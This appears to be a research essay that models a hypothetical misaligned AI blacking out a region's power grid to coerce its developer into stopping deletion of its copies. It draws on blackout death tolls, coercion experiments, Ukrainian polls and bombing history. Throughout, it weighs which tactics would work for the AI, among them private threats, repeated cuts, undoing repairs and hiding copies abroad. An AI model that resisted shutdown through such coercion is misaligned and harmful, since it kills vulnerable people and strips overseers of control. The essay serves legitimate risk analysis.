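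The daily death toll fell by about five sixths while many homes still had no power. Some dialysis clinics brought in generators and water filters from the mainland, and the island's population fell by about 4 per cent as people left. The frailest people may also have died early, leaving fewer at high risk. The studies cannot separate these effects, and deaths might not fall as much in a region that nobody could leave or supply.

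In the earlier example, humans with a stake of 1,000 who lost 10 a day could hold out for 100 days, or only 25 if the daily loss grew by 10 per cent a day. If the daily loss instead followed the course of deaths in Puerto Rico, they could hold out for more than a year. Deaths are only part of the loss, however, and lost income and exhaustion may well grow as deaths decline.

Short blackouts may only bring forward deaths that would soon have happened anyway. In Spain, the excess in deaths was no longer clear after a full week, perhaps because some very frail people died a few days early. But in New York the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August, so Anderson and Bell ruled out that explanation.

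Most of the people who die are old. Women aged 85 and over accounted for 98 of Spain's 167 excess deaths, and 125 of the 161 Texans who died of hypothermia were 60 or older. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* found that after Hurricane Irma in 2017, deaths in Florida nursing homes that had lost power were about 25 per cent higher in the first week than in those that had kept it, and about 10 per cent higher over 30 days.

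Poverty also increases the danger. Santos-Burgoa and colleagues found that deaths in Puerto Rico's least developed municipalities were 43 per cent above the expected level. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025) found that neighbourhoods with more old people, more shared buildings and more households without a car were more likely to have high mortality from chronic disease after the storm. The people deciding whether to concede would mostly be younger and better off than the people dying. That might make them slower to concede, though many would have elderly parents.

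### How large an attack a coercer would need

*Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), estimates that an attacker would have to cut off power to some 100 million people for about a week to cause $100 billion of economic damage. That is roughly ten thousand times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused so far, including those on Ukraine's. Such a blackout would kill roughly 1,000 to 10,000 people at death rates between Spain's and those of Puerto Rico's first two weeks. At Texas's death rate per day without power, it would kill about 19,000.

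An AI might not need to do $100 billion of damage to get what it wanted. If the January scenario, which involves four million people, lasted a month, it would cause about a sixth as much disruption as the attack in GovAI's estimate, but still more than a thousand times as much as anything on record. GovAI regards attacks causing $10 billion of damage as qualitatively easier, so the difficulty of an attack depends a good deal on how much harm the AI thinks it needs to do.

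GovAI found no single technical obstacle to the larger attack. The main difficulty is coordinating many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets. That difficulty is less reassuring about a misaligned AI than about human hackers, because an AI might be able to run many copies of itself and have them work together.

### The claim that most people would die within a year

People discussing grid failure often cite a much larger number, that up to 90 per cent of Americans would die within a year of losing the grid. It goes back to a July 2008 congressional hearing on electromagnetic pulse, the burst of energy from a high-altitude nuclear explosion that can destroy electronics. Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described William Forstchen's then-unpublished novel *One Second After*, in which 90 per cent of the population dies within a year, and asked whether that was realistic. William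 Graham, who chaired the official commission on the threat, replied that it was in the right range. He reasoned that the country might support about 30 million people as a mostly rural economy.

This was a rough guess about how many people the land could feed without modern infrastructure. Graham did not derive it from mortality data or from a model of how an outage develops. To kill 90 per cent of a population in a year, an outage would have to kill an average of about 2,500 people per million per day, more than 150 times the highest rate in Puerto Rico in the first two weeks after Maria. Cowan and colleagues counted about 10 per cent more deaths on the island in the six months after the hurricane than in the same months a year earlier.

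Puerto Rico does not refute the claim, because it could receive food, fuel and engineers from the mainland. If a whole continent lost its infrastructure and nobody could repair any of it, food deliveries would stop and famine could follow. The claim depends on that complete and permanent failure, and an AI that caused it would also lose the power stations and workers it needs. The 90 per cent figure is irrelevant to a regional blackout like the one in the January scenario.

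### Repair and preparation

Engineers can usually end a cascading blackout within 24 hours if the equipment is intact, according to *Electric Grid Cyberattack*, an analysis of how AI might assist attacks on the grid. Replacing destroyed transformers and generators takes months, though operators can make up some of the loss from reserve capacity. The analysis also describes a 2015 scenario from the insurer Lloyd's, in which malware damages fifty generators and blacks out much of the eastern United States. In that scenario, half the supply returns within three days and 90 per cent within 21 days.

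Repair at that speed would cut the toll in the January scenario by about two thirds. The Texan rate of 27 deaths per million for each day without power implies about 2,300 deaths among four million people in the first three weeks if nothing is repaired. If supply returned steadily on the Lloyd's timetable, residents would average just under eight of those days without power, and about 800 would die. But Lloyd's assumed a single attack. An AI still inside the control systems could cut the power again, and *Electric Grid Cyberattack* points out that operators who feared further damage might hesitate to reconnect working equipment. The AI could then prolong the outage without destroying anything more.

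Preparation can reduce deaths before any repairs begin. In the Phoenix simulation, reflective roofs on every building cut heat deaths by 66 per cent, and trees shading half of each street cut them by 27 per cent. The NYC Health Department found that only 58 per cent of New Yorkers had a working torch and three days' supply of food and water. The share was 70 per cent among those who lived with someone dependent on electrical equipment.

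In a January blackout, the most urgent job would be to keep dialysis clinics, nursing homes, water pumps and some heated public buildings running on generators. These sites would need regular deliveries of diesel, and so would the AI's two blacked-out data centres. If the government sent tankers to the hospitals first, the AI's losses would mount faster while its own slowed.

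## Surveys: whether threats weaken or harden people's resolve

At the Texan death rate, the January blackout would kill about 110 people a day. The argument for the AI's advantage depends on those deaths making the public more willing to concede. Decades of American polling give this some support, since public backing for a war has tended to fall as casualties rose, with the first few deaths having the largest effect. But some attacks appear to make the public more willing to fight. After Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941, American opinion swung from opposing war to favouring it.

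Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, explain why cases such as Pearl Harbor are hard to interpret. Americans may have been willing to fight Japan all along but had no need to until it attacked. The attack may have taught them that Japan was more ambitious or more dangerous than they had thought. They may also have wanted to win so that the sailors already killed would not have died for nothing. The last possibility is provocation by the attack itself, and researchers can't repeat the events of 1941 to separate it from the others.

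In a survey experiment, researchers write several versions of a story, give each respondent one at random, and ask everyone the same questions. If the groups answer differently, the difference between the stories is the likely reason.

### One dead pilot in three versions

In February 2016 Dafoe and colleagues recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. All of them read about a tense dispute over whether the American military could operate freely in the East China Sea. One group read nothing more, while another also read that China had shot down an American plane, killing the pilot.

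| Share willing to | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Use military force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic cost | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some American military deaths | 27% | 38% |
| Accept more than 3,000 such deaths | 5% | 7% |

People who read about the attack expected the dispute to cause more American deaths than the other group did, yet they were more willing to continue it. Reading about the attack also changed people's answers six to ten times as much as reading which country had the stronger forces in the region.

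However, it had given them new information. Those who read about it thought China's intentions were more aggressive, and it is reasonable to stand firmer against a more aggressive opponent. Dafoe and colleagues therefore wrote two more versions in which China's conduct was the same and only luck differed. In both, a Chinese plane made several dangerously close passes at an American one. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died.

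The two groups held much the same beliefs about China's strength and intentions, yet 58 per cent of those who read about the collision supported force, against 46 per cent of those who read about the near miss. The collision group was also more willing to bear economic costs (66 per cent against 58) and more tolerant of deaths and the risk of war, though chance could explain the last two differences. A weakness of the design is that some readers may have taken the collision as a sign that the Chinese pilot had flown more recklessly.

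In the last version, the American pilot died when his plane crashed in a storm on a routine patrol. His death had no detectable effect on any of the four main measures of resolve. If people harden simply because they don't want a loss to be wasted, this death should have hardened them too. An American death in the same dispute made people more determined only when an opponent was at least partly responsible.

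Dafoe and colleagues attribute this to concern for reputation and honour. Someone who backs down after being harmed may invite further demands and feel humiliated. Respondents' stated reasons loosely fit this explanation. Their main concern overall was avoiding a deadly conflict, but the shooting and the collision made them care more about punishing China and honouring the pilot, and less about the risk of war.

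Many respondents' resolve hardened, but few would accept heavy losses. After the plane was shot down, nearly two thirds would use force, but little more than a third would accept any military deaths in doing so, and only 7 per cent would accept more than 3,000. With no repairs, the January blackout would pass 3,000 deaths in about four weeks. This does not show when the public would give in, because respondents were thinking of soldiers and of access to a distant sea, and people might accept far more deaths to avoid living under a hostile AI. But people support resistance much more readily than they accept the deaths it would bring, and a poll on the first day of a blackout would mostly measure support for resistance.

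The experiment also involved only one death. It shows that harm can provoke people, but Dafoe and colleagues say they do not know when it does so and when it makes people give in instead. A country might be enraged by the first death but exhausted by the thousandth. Both effects could be present throughout, with the balance between them changing as losses grew.

They reviewed historical cases and suggest that harm provokes people most when it is deliberate, public, deadly and followed by no apology. Demands can provoke people even without any harm. In the 1790s French officials demanded bribes from American diplomats, and the American public responded with fury and the slogan "Millions for defense but not one cent for tribute". This may be why states usually word their threats vaguely or deliver them in private.

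The AI in the January scenario makes an explicit demand and proves its power by blacking out a city. If Dafoe and colleagues are right, it would do better to make its demand privately and without the blackout, so that ministers could concede without public humiliation. But ministers could easily dismiss a private threat as a bluff if the AI had not demonstrated its power.

### The urge to refuse

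People may also resist a threat simply because it is a threat. Psychologists call this reactance. *A 50-Year Review of Psychological Reactance Theory* (Rosenberg and Siegel, 2018) describes it as a motivation to restore a lost or threatened freedom. In *The Psychology of Coercion Failure* (2023), the political scientists Kathleen Powers and Dan Altman apply the idea to international politics, arguing that reactance helps explain why the targets of coercion resist.

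Unlike concern for reputation, reactance doesn't depend on other people knowing about a concession. A government that worried only about its reputation could safely give in to an AI if nobody ever found out. Ministers who felt reactance would still be inclined to refuse, because refusing restores their sense that the decision is theirs. In the attrition model, reactance would work like an addition to the humans' stake, because the AI's demand itself makes conceding more unpleasant.

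Most research on reactance concerns much milder pressure than a blackout. In *Pushing Reactance Theory*, Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025) ran an online experiment on how 955 people respond to advice. Compared with the alternatives, the results favoured the theory's predicted sequence, in which people first feel that their freedom is threatened and then react against the threat. In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages with 10,658 participants, partly because earlier findings on how reactance affects persuasion had been inconsistent. Ignoring a bossy leaflet about smoking brings no immediate penalty, whereas people who defy an AI in January lose their heating, so a small urge to refuse might not last beyond the first cold night.

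Defiance might also fade by itself. Bessarabova, in *The Dynamics of Reactance and Cognitive Structure*, tested messages about recycling and found signs that the effects of reactance do not last. If the same holds in a crisis, defiance would be strongest at the start, before holding out has caused much hardship, and weaker by the third week. She also added a line reminding people that they were still free to decide. The reminder seemed to work better after a forceful message than after a gentle one, where it may have done harm. An AI could do something similar by letting the government choose among several ways of complying.

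Experiments on cyberattacks are closer to the January scenario. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2022), Ryan Shandler and colleagues showed people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of attacks on critical infrastructure, some of them cyberattacks and others conventional. Among the cyberattacks, only those that killed people produced strong support for retaliation, and anger explained this support more than fear did.

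This suggests that people might see an outage as a nuisance at first and become outraged when it starts to kill. But most deaths in a blackout are hard to see, and New York's officials confirmed only a small fraction of those in the 2003 blackout. If the public hears only of a few carbon monoxide poisonings and blames faulty generators for them, a blackout could kill hundreds of people without provoking public outrage. Political pressure to concede would also be weaker, because people can't be frightened by deaths they don't know about.

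People can also want to retaliate without being willing to endure hardship. An angry public might demand a strike on the AI's data centres but be unwilling to spend a month without heat. Against another country, that combination can lead to a short bombing campaign followed by a deal. Retaliating against this AI means finding and deleting its copies, which is what it is trying to prevent. Public anger would therefore work against the AI even if it didn't make people more willing to endure hardship.

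### Whether a promise to stop is believable

A threat can also fail because the target expects no benefit from giving in. Strong states succeed in only about a third of their attempts at coercion, according to a summary of Pauly's *The Art of Coercion* (2025). Pauly argues that their targets often have little reason to comply because they fear punishment either way, which is called the assurance problem.

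In *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro tested how power affects whether a coercer's assurances are believed. In March 2018 they asked a nationally representative sample of 1,028 Americans to play the part of a policy adviser in a scenario set in 2025. China demands that the United States recognise its claim to a group of islands that Japan administers. It promises peaceful relations if the United States agrees and hints that it will harass American forces otherwise.

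Cebul and colleagues randomly varied whether China or the United States had the stronger forces in the region. They also randomly varied whether China had kept a five-year-old deal with Vietnam over other islands or had pressed Vietnam to reopen it. The table gives the average effect of each fact, on five-point scales for the two beliefs and a four-point scale for the willingness to resist.

| | China is stronger | China kept its earlier deal |
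|---|---|---|
| Belief that China would carry out its threat | +0.40 | no clear change |
| Belief that China would leave the US alone after a concession | −0.18 | +0.34 |
| Willingness to resist | −0.18 | −0.29 |

Power made China's threat more believable and its promise less believable. The effect on the threat was larger in this story, so power helped China overall. A record of restraint helped China more, making respondents about 13 per cent less willing to resist without making the threat look weaker.

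Cebul and colleagues warn that power may not always help. Their typical respondent thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so power could still make the threat much more convincing. When a target already believes the threat, extra power does little to make it more convincing but can still make the promise less believable. The AI in the January scenario could be in this position soon after its one-hour demonstration. Once ministers accept that it can black out the region, showing them that it can also shut off the water mainly gives them reason to ask what it will want next.

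An AI that stayed inside the grid's control systems could repeat its demand after every concession just by sending another message, whereas a state that wants to threaten again has to keep an army in place and keep its public's support. The political scientist Todd Sechser, whose work Cebul and colleagues build on, found that states are more likely to resist a challenger that is close by, has been aggressive towards them before and can easily project its power, and an AI inside the grid is about as close as a challenger can get.

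Whether a government should concede depends on how likely the AI is to repeat its demand. Suppose that each concession does the humans 20 units of harm, while refusing leads to a blackout that does 60 units of harm before engineers remove the AI. If the AI would never ask again, conceding does less harm. But if there is a chance q after every concession that the AI returns with the same demand, a government that always gives in will suffer 20/(1 − q) units of harm on average. This exceeds 60 when q is above two thirds, in which case the government should refuse the first demand.

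If each concession strengthens the AI, refusing becomes the better choice at a lower chance of another demand. Suppose that conceding once doubles the loss from either granting or refusing the next demand. The average loss from always conceding is then 20/(1 − 2q), where q is the chance of another demand, and refusing is better once q exceeds one in three. The AI in the scenario demands that its developer stop deleting its copies, which would certainly make it stronger. Ministers could reasonably put the chance of a second demand above one in three.

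The blackout itself would affect what people think the AI wants. Cebul and colleagues discuss an argument by the political scientist Max Abrahms that people infer an attacker's aims from its methods. On this view, a group that uses extreme violence seems to want something extreme, even if its stated demand is modest. An AI that let people freeze to win itself a reprieve would struggle to persuade anyone that a reprieve was all it wanted.

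A misaligned AI in its first crisis would also have no record of restraint. In the experiment, one kept agreement with Vietnam was enough to change people's answers, but the AI has kept no such agreement, and the crisis began because its developer caught it working against its instructions. Even a good record may do little to make promises believable. Libyan leader Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme after 2003, having sought and received assurances that the United States would not try to overthrow him. In 2011 the United States joined a military intervention against his government. Any government that remembers this has a reason to doubt a stronger party's promises.

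An AI could still try to make its promise believable. It has already shown that it can end the harm, by turning the lights back on after an hour, and not every attacker can do that. It could split the bargain into small steps, restoring one district for each day that the developer deletes nothing, so that neither side has to trust the other with much at a time. It could also hand some of its access back to the engineers before receiving anything. But all of these steps reduce its control of the grid, which it needs to stop the developer from resuming the deletions. Once it has given up the means of causing a blackout, it has no way to punish a broken promise, so the AI also needs assurance that the developer will keep its word.

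Respondents in this experiment were members of the public, but ministers would make the actual decision. Cebul and colleagues cite evidence that political elites are more patient than other people and think further ahead about what an opponent will do. If so, ministers might worry more than the public about the AI's next demand, and hold out longer than voters wanted.

### When the threat comes from a machine

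In all of these experiments on conflict, people or states made the threats. An AI might provoke people less. The pilot's death in a storm did not harden respondents' resolve, and many people could see a blackout caused by an AI in a similar way, as a malfunction for engineers to fix. They might then be angry at the company that built the AI, or at the government that allowed it onto the grid. That anger could speed up the search for the remaining copies of the AI, but it could also bring down the ministers who were refusing to concede.

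On the other hand, the AI, unlike a storm, has made a demand. People also get angry before they know who is responsible. When the American warship *Maine* sank off Cuba in 1898, the public was outraged although nobody knew whether the cause was a Spanish attack or an accident. Reactance may not need a human opponent, since Rosenberg and Siegel define it as a response to something, not necessarily someone, that threatens a person's freedom.

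Some people may resent pressure from a machine more than pressure from a person. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), a study of American and British attitudes to election campaigning, separates two reasons for disliking a message. People may react against an open attempt to change their minds, and they may also think it improper to use a machine for political persuasion. If the two add up, people would resent an AI that makes threats for both reasons. But people give up nothing by disliking a campaign message, and someone who finds it degrading to obey a machine might still do so to get the heating back on.

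A machine's threats may also be easier to believe. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, argues that a nuclear threat is more credible if an automated system would carry it out, because the leader can no longer back down. Their survey experiments with British members of Parliament and the British public supported this.

The automation in their scenarios is a tripwire that acts when somebody crosses a line and otherwise does nothing, which makes both the threat and the promise not to act believable. But an AI with its own aims could reconsider after the government has complied. People who pictured it as a tripwire might concede quickly, expecting it to keep to its terms, while people who pictured it as a schemer would believe the threat just as firmly but distrust the promise. Researchers could test this by giving respondents the same blackout and the same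 demand, and varying only whether a foreign state, a criminal gang, a simple program or a misaligned AI was behind it. Without such a test, they can only guess how a threat from a machine would affect people's resolve, or even whether it would weaken or harden it.

### What Ukrainians say about losing power

Respondents in these experiments answered in comfort, so the views of people under real pressure are better evidence. *Stand up like a Taiwanese* reports that as China has increased its pressure on Taiwan to accept unification, the public's will to resist has risen, driven by distrust of China and a weakening sense of shared identity with it. But China has not cut off Taiwan's electricity, so this case does not show how people would respond to losing it.

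Russia has tried to cut off Ukraine's electricity. It began large-scale attacks on the country's energy system in October 2022, about eight months into its full-scale invasion, and in the cold January of 2026 Ukrainians were living with much of their energy infrastructure destroyed. The Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), a polling organisation, has asked people about these attacks several times. Grushetskyi (2026) reports the latest results in *Ukraine's actions in the event of Russian attempts to leave Ukrainians without electricity*.

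Between 21 August and 10 September 2026, KIIS telephoned 1,003 adults in the territory that Ukraine's government controls. It asked what the country should do if Russia tried that winter to leave people without electricity, heat and sewage. One option was to continue armed resistance, even if some people went without these services for a time. The other was to accept any Russian demand so that people would have the services, even if this looked like a defeat.

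Seventy-seven per cent chose resistance, 12 per cent chose to accept any demand and 11 per cent were undecided. The sampling error was at most about four percentage points, though Grushetskyi notes that war adds errors pollsters cannot calculate. Support for resistance ranged from 68 per cent in the east to 83 per cent in the city of Kyiv, which Russia had been hitting with ballistic missiles since April.

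Many respondents answered from experience, having already spent winters with power cuts, and they expected another. The question also presented the return of heat and light as the result of accepting Russia's demands, an advantage that surrender would lack in reality. More than three quarters of respondents still refused. If people generally behaved as the argument from painlessness assumes, far more would have accepted.

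Earlier surveys also found majorities for holding out. In October 2022, soon after the attacks on the energy system began, 86 per cent wanted to go on fighting even if the shelling of cities continued, and 10 per cent wanted negotiations as soon as possible, even if that meant making concessions. In January 2026, 65 per cent were ready to endure the war for as long as necessary. The questions differed, so the change from 86 to 65 to 77 per cent is not evidence that resolve fell and then recovered. Respondents in January did not have to choose between fighting and heating, and someone who was not ready to endure the war indefinitely might still have rejected surrender.

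The 2022 and 2026 surveys are easier to compare, since respondents in both could choose between fighting on and giving way. Support for fighting on was nine points lower in 2026, but the share that would give way rose only from 10 to 12 per cent. Most of the change was towards being undecided, which rose from about 4 to 11 per cent. Giving way was also a harsher option in 2026, when it meant accepting any demand at all, so the results might have differed more if the wording had stayed the same. Four years of war may have made some Ukrainians less certain without making them willing to give way.

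Grushetskyi believes that the attacks have strengthened resolve. Between an earlier survey and one in late July and early August 2026, the share of people in Kyiv who were ready to endure for as long as necessary rose from 61 to 69 per cent, despite the missiles. The rise is consistent with provocation but is weak evidence for it. The figure for Kyiv had been 72 per cent in January, so the rise only recovered most of an earlier fall. If Kyiv supplied about a tenth of a sample of a thousand, roughly its share of the population, then only about a hundred people there answered each time, and a change of eight points could easily be chance. The national figure also rose, so the cause was not confined to the places under the heaviest attack. The surveys also cannot show how opinion in Kyiv would have changed without the missiles, which is the kind of comparison that Dafoe and colleagues designed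 their experiment to provide.

The results are better evidence that the attacks have failed to break people's resolve than that they have strengthened it. Even that failure matters a good deal to the question of who gives way first.

### How far the Ukrainian answers carry over

The survey left out everyone who had gone abroad since the invasion began, and they may include many of the people least able to bear the attacks. Their absence probably raises the share favouring resistance, but is unlikely to explain the majority. Even if one adult in six had left and all of them would have accepted any Russian demand, 64 per cent would still have favoured resistance and 27 per cent acceptance. KIIS also did not interview people living in occupied territory, though it did interview some who had moved out of it.

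Some respondents may have hidden their real views from a stranger on the telephone. For resistance to be a minority view, more than a third of the 77 per cent who chose it would have had to be hiding a different opinion. This is possible in a country at war, but the answers of people who distrusted President Zelensky are some evidence against it. They were presumably less worried about sounding disloyal, and 65 per cent of them still chose resistance, while 20 per cent would have accepted any demand.

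The forced choice is a more serious problem because respondents could choose only total defiance or total submission. Someone who would have traded a limited concession for a quiet winter could not say so, and might have picked resistance as the lesser evil. An AI that asked for a week's delay would be proposing the kind of bargain that the question left out. The result is therefore better evidence of how people would respond to a demand for permanent control than to a small first request.

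The wording also described the harm mildly, as "some people" going without services "for a time", and did not mention deaths. Russia's attacks have mostly caused intermittent outages, because crews repair the damage and operators ration the remaining power. A few hours of electricity a day can charge a phone, run a pump and warm a room. The AI in the January scenario threatens to cut off all power to a region indefinitely, which is harsher than what most Ukrainians have faced. The deaths in Texas suggest that a week without power in severe cold can kill people who would have coped with months of rationing.

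After more than four years of full-scale war, Ukrainians also have detailed evidence of what Russian rule would mean, and Grushetskyi attributes their determination to a belief that Russia threatens their existence. People facing an AI would have to imagine what losing to it would mean. Some would expect extinction, and others would expect the AI to take control but keep essential services running. How much people thought they had to lose would depend on which expectation spread, and the AI could try to spread the less frightening one, at least where people still had working phones.

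People's resolve may depend as much on whether they trust their leaders as on who the enemy is. Among Ukrainians who trusted Zelensky, 89 per cent chose resistance, 24 points more than among those who did not trust him. The influence may run both ways, since people who want to fight on have a reason to trust a president who is doing so. But a government that had let a company connect a dangerous AI to the grid, and had assured people that the system was safe, might have very little trust when it asked them to endure the cold.

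## Historical record: whether hardship makes societies concede

Polls measure what people think their country should do, but governments make the decision. Political scientists have collected several hundred cases since 1800 in which one side threatened or hurt another to get its way, and have recorded who gave in. Both sides were human in every case, and hardly any of the attackers relied mainly on cutting off electricity, but the cases still show how governments responded to real threats.

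### How often threats succeed

*Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001* (Sechser 2011) lists 210 cases in which one state demanded that another change something and threatened force if it refused. Scholars call such threats compellent to distinguish them from deterrent threats, which aim to keep things as they are. Sechser counts a threat as a success only if the target complied with the main substance of the demand, so partial compliance counts as a failure.

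| Threats | Number | Target complied in full |
|---|---|---|
| All | 210 | 41% |
| Challenger spent more than the target on its armed forces | 163 | 36% |
| Challenger spent less | 47 | 60% |
| Only the challenger had nuclear weapons | 33 | 18% |
| Challenger mobilised troops or held manoeuvres | 162 | 50% |
| No such show of force | 48 | 13% |

Stronger states did worse, which is odd if targets comply because they fear harm. Selection may explain part of this. A weak state has little reason to threaten a strong one unless it expects the target to give way, while a strong state can risk making demands that will probably fail. Some challengers hope for a refusal, as Austria did when it sent Serbia an ultimatum in July 1914. Sechser keeps such threats in his list because people can often recognise them as insincere only in hindsight. He leaves out unspoken demands, so a strong state's recorded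 successes don't include cases where a weak state did what the strong state wanted before being asked.

Also, a challenger whose threat fails can still get what it demanded by using force. Iraq rejected American demands to leave Kuwait in 1990, and the United States and its allies then drove the Iraqi army out. Sechser records this as a failed threat followed by a successful use of force. An AI that still needs people to do things for it might not have the option of using force.

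The AI in the January scenario would be making a compellent threat, because its developer is already deleting copies. If it had made the threat before the deletions began, it would have been trying to deter them, and scholars widely believe that deterrence is easier. Sechser lists several of their reasons. Giving in to a demand for change may invite more demands, it is more humiliating than holding off from an action, and people hate losing something they already have.

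The last two rows of the table are relevant to whether the AI should have blacked out a city to prove its power. The survey experiments suggested that a public, harmful demonstration would provoke people. But in Sechser's cases, only 6 of the 48 threats made without a show of force succeeded. Threats with a show of force succeeded more often, though the show of force may not be the reason, because states that mobilise are probably the ones that care most about the issue.

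The 41 per cent figure is not a sound estimate of the chance that a government would give in to an AI. Sechser excluded threats made during wars and threats by anyone other than a state. About 85 per cent of his pairings had a minor power as the target. The typical demand was for a piece of territory or a change of policy, which a government can usually concede and survive.

### Bombing cities and bombing armies

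A blackout that has already started is more like a bombing campaign than a diplomatic threat. Horowitz and Reiter's *When Does Aerial Bombing Work?* (2001) covers every attempt to coerce a country with air power between 1917 and 1999. The attempts succeeded in 19 of 53 cases, or 36 per cent, according to the count quoted in The Dish's *How Effective Is Air Power?* (2013).

Horowitz and Reiter also found that coercion was more likely to work when the target's military was more vulnerable, but that the vulnerability of its civilians made no difference. Whether the target was a democracy didn't matter either. Coercion was less likely to work when the attacker demanded a change of leadership.

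The argument from painlessness predicts that a society with more to lose will concede sooner, so the result on civilians is evidence against it. That evidence is not conclusive, because a moderate effect could easily go undetected in only 53 cases. Bombing also tends to damage a city piece by piece, and losing heat, water and light across a whole region at once may be worse than most of what these civilians faced.

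The political scientist Robert Pape reached a similar view in *Bombing to Win*, after studying more than thirty air campaigns. He argues that an attacker succeeds by defeating the enemy's military strategy, not by attacking its economy, people or leaders. Scholars call the first approach denial and the second punishment. A target facing denial gives in because it can no longer see a way to win, however much or little it has suffered. An article on the defence website War on the Rocks calls Pape's account of strategic attack a "problematic narrative". It points out that historians have since reinterpreted the campaigns he relied on, and that newer wars have added evidence.

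In the January scenario, the government's strategy is to find the AI's copies and restore the grid. Killing people with cold is punishment, while denial would mean making the repairs fail, for example by shutting down each line as soon as engineers restored it. If Pape is right, ministers would be more likely to give in to an AI that kept undoing the repairs than to one that only let the death toll rise. By the same reasoning, restoring one district and keeping it lit could greatly strengthen a government's resolve, even while people elsewhere were still dying.

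Extreme harm to civilians has sometimes preceded surrender. The Boers lost the South African War of 1899 to 1902 after Britain put their families in camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, more than all the combatants killed on both sides. Arreguín-Toft explains such outcomes mainly by the loss of capacity. Guerrillas depend on civilians for food, information and recruits, and the camps took them away, so the case is closer to denial than it first appears. He adds that the Boer commanders had chosen guerrilla war partly because they trusted the British to treat their families decently.

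### Three explanations of why the strong lose

Mack argued that the weaker side can win because it has more at stake and so more resolve. Arreguín-Toft tested a rival theory on about 170 wars between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least five times as powerful as the other, measured by population and armed forces. The weaker side won nearly 30 per cent of them, and won more often as time went on. He argues that if an imbalance of power produced the imbalance of resolve, the weaker side should have won equally often in every period. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some of these wars ended quickly and others dragged on.

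Arreguín-Toft attributes the outcome to whether the two sides use the same kind of strategy. A direct strategy attacks or defends with armed forces. An indirect one targets the opponent's will to fight, through guerrilla war or by harming civilians. When both sides used the same approach, the stronger side won 76 per cent of the wars, which lasted 2.7 years on average. When the approaches differed, the weaker side won 63 per cent, and the wars averaged 4.9 years.

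His second percentage rests on few cases, since the shares he gives for each half-century imply that the approaches differed in only about 22 wars. His coding also favors his theory. He classed bombing as an indirect attack if the attacker kept accepting civilian deaths after its own assessments had cast considerable doubt on the campaign, so a campaign that was already failing was more likely to fall into the group that his theory expects to fail.

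The theory can favour either side in the January scenario, depending on which is treated as the attacker. The AI attacks the public's will while engineers directly defend the grid, and that mismatch is bad for the AI. But the government also attacks, by hunting for copies of the AI. The AI avoids its pursuers and inflicts losses on them, much as guerrillas do, and that mismatch favours the AI. However, guerrillas need a refuge and a supportive population. The AI might find a refuge in a foreign data centre, but the centre's operators would be hosting it unknowingly, and most would stop once they found out.

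The political scientist Patricia Sullivan offers a third explanation, that the outcome depends on whether the stronger side's war aim needs the target's compliance. An army can seize a port however much the defenders are willing to suffer, but if it wants a population to stop helping rebels, the people have to decide to stop, so their tolerance for hardship matters much more than the army's strength.

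I think this distinction does the most to clarify the January scenario.

The AI needs its developer to stop deleting copies and not resume, so it depends on what people will tolerate. The government wants to delete the AI, which doesn't require the AI's cooperation, so the AI's tolerance for loss won't protect a copy that investigators have found. If the AI could reach its goal without people, for example by copying itself somewhere nobody could access, human endurance would have little influence on the result.

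### Whether giving in invites more demands

Selection alone does not explain Sechser's finding that strong challengers do badly. A year earlier, in *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) argued that targets resist strong challengers to protect their reputation, because a state that appeases an aggressor looks like an easy victim next time. A challenger that understood this could compensate the target by demanding less or offering a payment. But he argues that military strength makes challengers more likely to underestimate how much conceding would damage the target's reputation, and so to offer too little. His example is the 1939 crisis in which Finland refused Soviet demands for territory and then had to fight.

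Suppose that by conceding to a demand, the target would lose 20 from the demand itself and another 30 from looking weak, while by fighting it would lose 40. The target refuses because it would lose more by conceding. A challenger that counts only the 20 expects the target to concede, but one that counts all 50 could persuade it by also offering something worth a little over 10.

In *Assurance and Self-Assurance under Power Imbalance*, Debs (2024) doubts this account. Sechser assumes that the weaker state thinks another clash is more likely than the stronger state does, and Debs sees no clear reason why it would. In most models of reputation, the stronger party worries more because it has more commitments to protect. Debs also questions whether distrust of later promises causes war at all. In his two-round bargaining model, a target that expects harsher terms in the second round simply asks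 for more in the first.

Debs explains these wars as two gambles. The strong side makes a harsh demand, hoping that its opponent will collapse in the first battle and need no further concessions. The weak side refuses, hoping that it will survive the battle and that the strong side will then tire. He applies this to the Pacific War between Japan and the United States. In a blackout, the AI may similarly hope that the government falls apart within days, and the government may hope to get through the first weeks and then face an opponent that is running out of copies.

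Asking for more at the start would mean, for instance, that the AI hands back half of its access to the grid before the developer stops deleting anything. That works only if the AI has enough to hand over, and it did not in the earlier example of shifting power.

A government might also care about its reputation with others. Even if it expected to destroy this AI within a year, conceding could teach criminals, hostile states and other AI systems that blackouts work.

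### North Vietnam, 1965 to 1968

In 1965 the United States had about ten times North Vietnam's population and ten times its armed forces. That March it began a bombing campaign called Rolling Thunder, which lasted until a week before the presidential election of November 1968. Its main purpose was to hurt North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the guerrilla war in the South.

The planners intended the campaign to signal American determination through gradually increasing pressure. They also tried to limit what they demanded. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said in February 1966 that the United States did not aim to destroy or overthrow the Communist government. North Vietnam fought back with fighter aircraft and a growing network of radar and missiles. On the ground in the South, American forces destroyed North Vietnam's regular units in battle after battle. The North responded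 by moving in so close that the Americans could not safely use artillery or aircraft, and by putting more of its resources into guerrilla war.

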